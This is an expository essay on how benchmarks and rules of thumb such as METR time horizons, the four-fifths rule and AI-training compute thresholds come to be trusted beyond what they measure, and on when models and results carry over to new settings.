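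The past data give much less guidance about the more distant future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to METR's results. The models fit the past about equally well but make very different predictions. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on how much easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR's note, changing that setting alone can move the forecast arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

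The meaning of the axis also becomes uncertain. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, but every task in METR's original set is self-contained and involves no back-and-forth with a person. The note asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee. Results on these tasks can't settle the question.

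### Does the graph describe research inside AI companies?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that its researchers were giving coding agents increasingly complex work. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave estimates of how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

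| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI concluded "humans are still central to AI development".

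These rates are far below what a reader of METR's graph might expect. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 90% of tasks that take a person 3 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed about half as many.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap by comparing 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those that benchmarks imply. For the benchmark horizons, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and converts that score into a METR-style horizon. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, and which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9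 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The comparison assumes that the index converts reliably into hours, even at lengths where METR had few tasks. It also assumes that the companies' estimates of human effort measure roughly the same thing as METR's timings, and that an agent's failures reflect its ability rather than flaws in the tasks.

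Naam lists three of the critics' objections. The first is that the index may be the wrong measure. A poor conversion could change the ratios a lot, but it can't explain why agents completed fewer than half of the 2–4 hour tasks, since that figure doesn't involve the index. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could account for part of the larger ratios, which use the best models available, but it doesn't affect the comparison of OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own data.

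The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to use data it has no permission to open. Suppose a tenth of the tasks given to the invented model are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 22. Its 50% horizon falls much less, from 4 hours to about 3. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

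The choice of 80% also affects how fast the companies' agents seem to be improving. METR's curve can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's published rates by treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. A fit to two points is crude, and the 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, in which case the rates understate the progress.

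Naam's evidence counts against forecasters who read the benchmark's hours as hours of actual research, and it gives the first rough idea of how wrong that reading can be. None of this shows that METR measured its own tasks badly. METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that people can't tell from a horizon what they can delegate.

How much the gap should change their dates depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If AI is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, the delay gets longer every year. OpenAI's figures suggest that, at 50% success, it is improving somewhat more slowly on real work. The horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, while doubling every 3.6 months would have made it grow 3.8-fold.

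## How does a local tool gain wider authority?

METR published its graph with warnings about how to read it, but some forecasters still treated the hours as hours of real work. In many such histories, the steps come in roughly the same order. Somebody turns a judgement into a number, and other people repeat the number without its conditions. It gets a name that covers more than anyone measured, and its users come to trust it more than its builders did. As more people use it, switching to something else gets harder, and eventually someone writes the number into a rule or law.

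*Rendering to Authority Under Constraint* (Swanson, 2026), a self-published essay, lists similar stages, ending with institutions that depend so heavily on a score or category that people find it hard to challenge. The essay offers an argument but no data. Of the steps above, researchers have measured the loss of conditions most directly. Evidence for the others comes mainly from histories of particular tools, which can show that a step happened but not how often it happens or how much it matters.

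### How a number loses its conditions

The historian Theodore Porter, in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, called quantification a "technology of distance" because people can use a number without knowing who produced it or sharing that person's expertise. Porter argued that officials rely on numbers most when they face distrust from outsiders. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform as railways, utilities and rival agencies opposed its dams and canals. Uniform calculations left less room for the engineers' judgement but were easier to defend.

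In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described how people make unlike things comparable by turning differences of kind into differences of amount. The organ-failure score SOFA does this. A patient with 4 points for failing lungs and a patient with 1 point for each of four organs both total 4. A triage officer can use the total to rank them against other patients, but can't tell from it which organs are affected. Porter, Espeland and Stevens all argue from historical cases and did not test the idea experimentally.

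The best measurements of how often citations leave out a finding's original conditions come from medicine. In 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter about 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic. Only four patients with no history of addiction had become addicted. The letter didn't cover people who take opioids at home for months. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues found that, of 608 publications citing the letter, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital.

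Claims can also lose their conditions before a journalist sees them. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release overstated what the research showed about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This is a correlation, and a tempting result might have led both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. But members of the same group later ran a randomised trial in which they suggested changes to press releases before publication. Headlines tended to follow the wording of the releases, most clearly where press officers had accepted the changes. Both studies are about research findings, but metrics probably lose their conditions in the same way.

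A metric's name can lead people to claim more than it measures, even if everyone reports the number correctly. Users who see "selection-rate ratio: 0.7" may ask what was selected and from whom, while users who see "disparate impact: 0.7" may think the program has found a breach of discrimination law. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, uses the term "standing substitution" for the general pattern in which something passes a genuine but limited test and people then cite the pass as grounds for a stronger claim without adding evidence. Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation checks out, but whose main causal argument repeats an earlier scholar's without re-examining the counterevidence. The citation check is sound, but a platform goes beyond what it shows by listing the report as an established interpretation. Jing's argument is conceptual.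 An experiment could test the effect of names by showing two groups of users the same metric under different names and comparing how much they trust it.

Users may also know less about a tool's weaknesses than its builders do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed this in 1990 after studying the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers knew how little their test flights could prove about accuracy in a war, and outsiders who opposed the programme also had doubts. People who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them were the most confident. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the *certainty trough*.

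The certainty trough has exceptions. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent years observing climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some were too attached to their models to see the flaws, and that scientists who worked with observations could be better judges. The Gaussian copula is a different kind of exception, because many of the bank modellers who used it distrusted it. The trough is still a reasonable first guess about who will be overconfident.

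Once a tool is in common use, people have a good reason to keep using it whatever they think of it. Suppose ten laboratories report results on one metric, and somebody invents a better one. The first laboratory to switch can't compare its results with those of the other nine, so each waits, even though all ten would gain by switching together. This helps explain why researchers kept scoring language models with Perspective API. A rule requiring the tool gives it more authority still, because people who doubt its results may have to use it anyway.

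### The four-fifths rule

American law forbids some employment practices that apply the same rules to everyone but exclude a protected group disproportionately, an effect called *disparate impact*. The four-fifths rule is a quick check for it. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. This is below 0.8, so a federal agency will generally take it as evidence of disparate impact.

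In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for choosing 80%, but they quote an account from the meeting where the guidance was drafted. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but knew that enforcement staff couldn't carry one out. One group favoured a threshold of 70% and another 90%, so they compromised on 80%. Employers who passed the check would need no further statistics.

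In a 1974 memo, federal officials used the rule to decide which employers to examine further, and in 1978 several agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to pick the serious ones. In their commentary, the agencies described the rule as a practical aid that was "not intended as a legal definition".

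A court requires much more than a ratio of selection rates. The plaintiff must choose the right population for comparison, show that the disparity is too large to be explained by chance, and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. It may still lose if it refused an alternative that would have worked as well and discriminated less.

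In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula for computer scientists. A set of decisions has "disparate impact", on their definition, if

Pr(yes | minority group) / Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

The formula turned the check from evidence of disparate impact into its definition, and extended it from employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion, to any yes-or-no decision. It also changed the comparison group. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the formula compares it with the majority. Suppose an employer hires 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants, who are the majority, and 45% of Black applicants. Under the Guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75, which calls for a closer look. Under the formula, it is 45/50, or 0.9, which passes.

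Outside hiring, it may be unclear which outcome to count. If a bank approves 98% of loan applications from men and 96% of those from women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the bank refuses women twice as often as men.

The formula also drops the Guidelines' exceptions for sample size. If an employer hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, although hiring one more woman would have made the ratio 1. If an employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes, although the gap is about eleven times the standard error and can't plausibly be chance. Courts prefer tests of statistical significance for this reason, and Watkins and Chen cite a recent federal case in which passing the four-fifths check wasn't a sufficient defence.

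Programmers then built the formula into toolkits that check AI models for bias. Watkins and Chen looked at seven in early 2022, and six suggested the 80% threshold. Aequitas applied it to other measures too, such as false-positive rates. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Two commercial products used the threshold in finance, although American fair-lending regulations don't mention the rule.

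Watkins and Chen warn that people had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times. That figure overstates the problem, because about 390,000 of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that neither suggests a threshold nor calls the ratio "disparate impact". The other three toolkits with download counts had about 284,000 in total. A download also doesn't show that anybody made a bad legal judgement. But the paper does describe one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AI Fairness 360, found 80% there, and used it.

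Meanwhile the rule was losing legal importance. The agency whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo no longer mentions the rule in its compliance manual. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. That description fits the 1978 Guidelines, but withdrawing them would not remove the number from software that already uses it.

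The ratio is still useful to a programmer. It takes a second to compute, and a model that approves one group half as often as another deserves investigation in lending or housing as much as in hiring. But a toolkit that turns 0.8 into a pass mark creates a problem, because users can take a pass to mean that they don't need to investigate further.

### Training-compute thresholds

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so a thousand of these chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

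Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and the law then classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that July *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observed that 10²⁶ had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

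*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main defence of these thresholds. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.51.

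Heim and Koessler recommend compute anyway, but only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse. Regulators should then use capability tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. In general, cruder proxies should trigger lighter and more reversible duties.

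The AI Act mostly follows this pattern. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. But the duty to reduce risks seems to go beyond filtering. Heim and Koessler hope that the Act's codes of practice will tie particular safeguards to evaluation results.

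*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about how much regulators should rely on compute thresholds. Some support the thresholds if regulators use them well, and some would combine compute with more direct measures of risk. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that regulators should avoid such thresholds.

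Hooker objects partly because the relationship keeps changing. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual. Less than a year later, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) pointed out that developers could make a model more capable by using more compute for *inference* (running the finished model). A model trained below the threshold might then match one above it. This has limits, since an older model given 100,000 times the usual compute may be unable to use most of it. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

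*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that benchmark scores vary substantially among models with similar training compute. This only slightly weakens the case for using training compute as a filter, because a second test can assess the models the filter catches. It would be a serious objection to using compute alone to decide what a developer may do.

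The regulators also have to trust the compute figure. Heim and Koessler see an advantage in the fact that outsiders such as cloud providers could verify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it reviewed still rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year. In mid-2024 only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10²⁶. It isn't obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. There would be reason to raise it if models just above it turned out to be harmless or small companies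 started crossing it.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, though experts and EU governments had asked for one. The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or have a model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

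Some proposals would give compute much more authority than any law does now. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The second would ban all training above the same level that triggers notification and evaluation in Europe.

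*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest limit. It would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, which takes 16 advanced chips about a week, and prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the paper's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Heim and Koessler would expect the opposite arrangement, since they hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal.

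The proposal's drafters set the compute limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better algorithms, and accept that it will also stop harmless models. If missing one dangerous model would be catastrophic, a very cautious limit can make sense even if compute is a crude proxy for danger. But that argument needs evidence about where the danger starts, and compute's usefulness as a filter isn't such evidence.

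### The portability trap and function creep

Researchers have named two patterns that overlap with overextension. The first is the "portability trap", which *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines as a failure to understand how a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another.

Selbst and colleagues trace the trap to the way programmers learn to work. Programmers admire code that runs anywhere, and people in machine learning group problems by mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so one algorithm appears to suit all three. But the errors have different consequences. A résumé screener that wrongly passes a weak candidate wastes an interview, while a risk score that wrongly flags a defendant may keep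 that person in jail. A definition of fairness that equalises one kind of error may therefore be right for one setting and wrong for the other. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness.

Statistical methods for moving a model between datasets don't solve this problem, because they treat a new context only as a change in the data. Selbst and colleagues also use the four-fifths rule as an example of a legal procedure that computer scientists had reduced to a formula. Two of those colleagues, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2015 paper that introduced the formula.

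The second pattern is *function creep*, in which a system gradually takes on functions beyond its original one. The term is so familiar to people who study technology and surveillance that, as Koops remarks, they rarely define it. An essay from the AI Now Institute gives the example of a company that uses a system to control who may enter its grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks.

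*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. On this account, each step looks like a small extension of existing use, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. People who call the change "creep" are criticizing it. They are drawing attention to the difference in kind and demanding a debate that hasn't taken place.

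In the portability trap, somebody carries a tool into a new setting, possibly in a single step, without understanding how the setting differs. In function creep, the system's purpose changes, even though its location, its owner and the people in its records can stay the same. Even if the attendance records are perfectly accurate, the workers can still object that they agreed to a system for controlling entry, not for tracking their hours. Better evidence of accuracy would help with the portability trap but wouldn't address the workers' objection.

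The four-fifths formula closely fits the portability trap. A legal compute threshold that first triggered reports and later triggered bans would be more like function creep, but only by analogy, because Koops's definition covers data-processing systems.

### Do people use these tools because nothing better exists?

People may know a tool's limits well and still rely on it because they have no better option, whereas all these mechanisms suggest that they trust it too much because they don't know its limits. The record on compute thresholds supports this explanation. The treaty proposal describes limiting training by capability as preferable, and calls compute "an available proxy". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as "pragmatic, albeit indirect", on the ground that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. Compute can't detect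 those failures either, and only ensures that somebody pays attention to every large model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds inevitably centre on what people can measure, even where that doesn't capture the whole risk.

The two explanations make different predictions. People who knowingly put up with a crude tool would be expected to say what is wrong with it, limit what depends on it, and replace it when something better becomes practical. Employment regulators did much of this. They called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and used it to choose cases, and one agency dropped it from its manual after computers made significance tests easy.

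Ignorance of the law and the convenience of a single pass mark explain what happened in software better than scarcity does. A program that can compute the ratio can compute a significance test almost as quickly, and its documentation can easily mention the exceptions.

A tool can also pass from people who know its limits to people who don't. The Californians who settled on 80% in 1972 knew it was a compromise between 70% and 90%. The data scientist who took the figure from AI Fairness 360 found it there as a suggested threshold for fairness.

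## When does reuse in a new setting work?

The data scientist who took the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 had no evidence that it suited the new use. Many other borrowings have worked well. Equations are some of the clearest examples, since scientists in unrelated fields often use the same ones.

### Equations that move between sciences

Near the end of the First World War, when there was little fishing in the upper Adriatic, predatory fish became more common there. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations for the numbers of prey (x) and predators (y):

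dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (−c + dx)y

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, prey multiply at rate a, but more slowly when there are many predators. Predators die off at rate c unless they have enough prey to eat. Alfred Lotka reached these equations before Vito Volterra did, from general principles that also covered chemical reactions. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of this form for employment and labour's share of national income. High employment pushes up wages, which reduces profits and investment, so employment falls again.

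The philosopher Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, calls an equation with no subject matter attached a *formal template*. It is not a claim about the world until somebody adds a mapping, for example by letting x be the number of sardines. Without the mapping, Volterra's equations contain nothing about fish, so their success with fish is no evidence that they work for wages. According to Humphreys, a template's use in a new field is justified if the assumptions behind it hold there. Volterra's equations assume, for example, that prey without predators increase in proportion to their number. Goodwin derived the same equations from economic assumptions instead, so Humphreys doesn't count this as the transfer of a template. Economists could still borrow the methods for solving such equations.

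People often reuse a model without checking that its assumptions hold in the new setting. In one model of how networks grow, each new member links to an existing member with a probability proportional to the number of links that member already has. A paper with 20 citations is then twice as likely as a paper with 10 to get the next one. This produces a *power law*, in which a few members have an enormous number of links. Redner tested the assumption directly on over a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, and it held for papers with up to 100 citations. Researchers have also applied the model to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that the web grew this way. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one doesn't show which process produced it.

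### From magnets to memory

The Ising model, published in 1925, represents a piece of iron as a large number of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin Sᵢ points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy of the whole is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the interaction between spins i and j. If J is positive, the energy is lower when the two spins agree, so neighbours tend to line up and the iron becomes magnetic. Above a critical temperature, heat destroys the alignment. By the 1960s physicists valued the model less as a description of iron than as a way to study *cooperative phenomena*, in which many simple parts produce large-scale order by interacting.

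*Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) traces how the Ising model came to be used in neuroscience. In the 1970s David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick adapted it to spin glasses, alloys in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others to point in opposite directions. No arrangement satisfies every pair, so many different arrangements have low energy, whereas in the Ising model at most two do. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield saw that each of these arrangements could be a stored memory. In his model the spins became neurons, either active (+1) or inactive (−1). He set the interactions using the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that neurons active at the same time become more strongly connected. To store a single pattern ξ, the rule sets the interaction between neurons i and j to Jᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ.

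Suppose four neurons have stored the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, +1). The fourth neuron adds up the signals from the other three:

(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

The sum is negative, so the neuron switches to −1. The network has restored the pattern, and its energy has fallen from 0 to −6.

Hopfield borrowed the mathematics of the spin glass and the question of what many simple interacting parts can do together. Knuuttila and Loettgers call this combination a *model template*. The link to neurons was new, so Hopfield had to reinterpret the interactions as stored memories and add a rule for how the neurons change over time. The model also makes the unrealistic assumption that any two neurons affect each other equally strongly, which guarantees that the energy never rises. The model therefore shows how a network of simple units could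 recall a whole memory from part of it. Whether brains do it this way is a question for neuroscience, and the model's success with magnets is not evidence either way.

Humphreys thinks that scientists who can check a template's assumptions don't need to rely on a resemblance between the old field and the new one. In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers reply that without such an analogy it is hard to explain why anyone tries a particular template in a particular field. Both views can be right, because the resemblance between magnets and memory gave Hopfield a reason to try the spin-glass equations but couldn't show that they were true of neurons. Bradley and Thébault, cited in *Model templates* (Knuuttila and Loettgers 2023), require a "re-sanctioning" when a model moves to a new domain.

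### Carrying a causal effect to a new population

A trial's result is harder to reuse in a new setting than an equation because it is a claim about particular people. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a causal effect measured in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average.

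Suppose the treatment raises a health score by 10 points in the young and 2 points in the old. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If only 20% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect in New York is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. The general formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is the age group, do(x) means that somebody assigns treatment x instead of letting people choose it, and the asterisk marks the new population. The formula takes the chance of outcome y within each age group from the trial and averages these chances, weighted by each group's share of the new population.

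The formula assumes that the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. If most old New Yorkers took another drug that cancels the treatment, the effect among them would be close to zero and the New York average would be about 2 points, not 3.6. Knowing everyone's age wouldn't reveal the mistake. The trial also has to include every group that matters, because if it enrolled nobody over 70, there would be no estimate for that group to reweight.

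Reweighting by the wrong variable can create an error where there was none. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a study that recorded language skill instead of age. Suppose that skill doesn't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, and that in Los Angeles all of the old and a quarter of the young are highly skilled. Half of the highly skilled are then young, so their average effect is 6 points. The less skilled are all young, so their average effect is 10. Another city has the same age distribution, but three-quarters of its young people are highly skilled because schools teach language earlier. Reweighting by skill gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 points. The true average is still 8.4, because the two cities have the same age distribution and people of the same age respond the same way. If nobody measured age, researchers can't tell from the data whether the cities differ in age or only in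 schooling.

The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, if z is cholesterol level and the treatment lowers cholesterol, people move between groups during the trial, so the groups' shares before treatment are the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula for one such case, under further assumptions.

One general method for applying a trial's results to a new population is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose causes might work differently there. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its causes work the same way in both populations. A set of rules then determines from the diagram whether the effect in the new population can be calculated, and from which data. If every variable is marked, the trial doesn't help calculate that effect.

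Researchers have to draw the diagram from what they know about the two populations, and it may be wrong. Still, drawing it forces them to state their assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Recalibrating a risk model

A hospital that borrows a model for predicting illness can often correct its probabilities without rebuilding it. The usual method takes each original prediction p and fits two numbers, a and b, to what happened to the hospital's own patients:

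log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the *odds*, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The number a is the *intercept* and b is the *slope*. With a = 0 and b = 1, the predictions don't change.

A new intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. This corrects predictions that are all too high or all too low. They can be too high, for example, when the illness is rarer at the new hospital for reasons the model doesn't include. A slope below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Overfitted models usually need one, because their high predictions are too high and their low ones too low.

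| Original prediction | After a new intercept that halves the odds | After a new slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 18.7% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Hospitals often fit the intercept and slope together, which requires enough local patients. With 100 cases of the illness, a hospital can estimate the overall rate to within roughly 20% of its value, which is usually enough for a useful intercept. A reliable slope generally requires more cases.

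Neither correction changes the order of the patients as long as the slope is positive, so each column of the table runs from lowest to highest and the AUC stays the same. Epic's first sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, and recalibration would not have changed that. For a model with an AUC of 0.5, the best slope is typically close to zero, which gives every patient a predicted risk near the hospital's average. Those predictions are well calibrated overall, but they can't help anybody decide whom to treat first. A hospital with this problem needs better variables or a retrained model.

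Recalibration can't fix a wrong target either. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care predicted their costs, and recalibrating it to local costs would only make it better at predicting costs. Suppose a hospital instead recalibrated the score to the number of chronic illnesses, by fitting an intercept and slope. Black and white patients with the same score would get the same prediction, even though Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had about one more chronic illness on average than white patients with that score. The remedy is to train a model on the new target, as insurers did when they rebuilt credit scores to predict claims.

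### Do the best image classifiers stay the best?

Someone choosing between models may need only their ranking, which often changes less in a new setting than their accuracy does. The classic evidence comes from image classification, where researchers tested dozens of models on the same new photographs.

ImageNet models lost accuracy on newly collected photographs but kept almost the same order. The loss was very regular, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019):

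new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that had scored 80% would be expected to score about 68.6%, and one that had scored 70% about 57.5%. AlexNet, the 2012 model that revived interest in neural networks, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but stayed in 64th place. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third. When the team used only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Small choices about which photographs to keep therefore changed accuracy a lot but hardly changed the order of the models.

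The team made those photographs as similar to the originals as it could. In *ImageNot* (2024, revised 2025), Salaudeen and Hardt instead built a dataset that was deliberately unlike ImageNet. It was the same size but had 1,000 different classes, and a program chose the images by their web captions, with no human check. A classifier could tell which of the two datasets an image came from 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new images. They fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get, to avoid nudging the designs into the expected ranking.

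All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, though the best design beat the worst by a factor of about 1.5 on both. This is strong evidence that ImageNet's peculiarities didn't determine which designs did best. But the nine designs span about a decade of progress, so many of the gaps between them were large. The result also concerns designs retrained on the new data, and using a trained model on new images without retraining is a harder case.

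The order of models has also failed to carry over. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) adapted 19 ImageNet models to six practical tasks, such as grading eye disease and identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. On four of the tasks, newer designs brought little or no improvement once models had passed about 70% on ImageNet. Ten more points on ImageNet went with at most about half a point more on the task. Better results were still possible. In the eye-disease competition, the winning entry scored 0.936 for agreement with the clinicians' grades, while the team's best submission scored 0.896. Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance well on other collections of web images, but less well on images from elsewhere.

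Later work found the same unevenness in models tested on altered images. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports that accuracy on ImageNet has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on two close variants of it, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs.

A model with a higher overall score can also do worse on the cases that matter to a particular user. Suppose a test has 600 ordinary photographs and 400 of animals in unusual places. Model A gets 80% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the unusual ones right, or 680 in total. Model B gets 90% and 40%, or 700 in total. B has the higher overall score, but a biologist who studies animals in unusual places should choose A. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely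 used tests and found subsets in which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test. Because the search was designed to find such reversals, it shows that they exist but not how often a user would encounter one.

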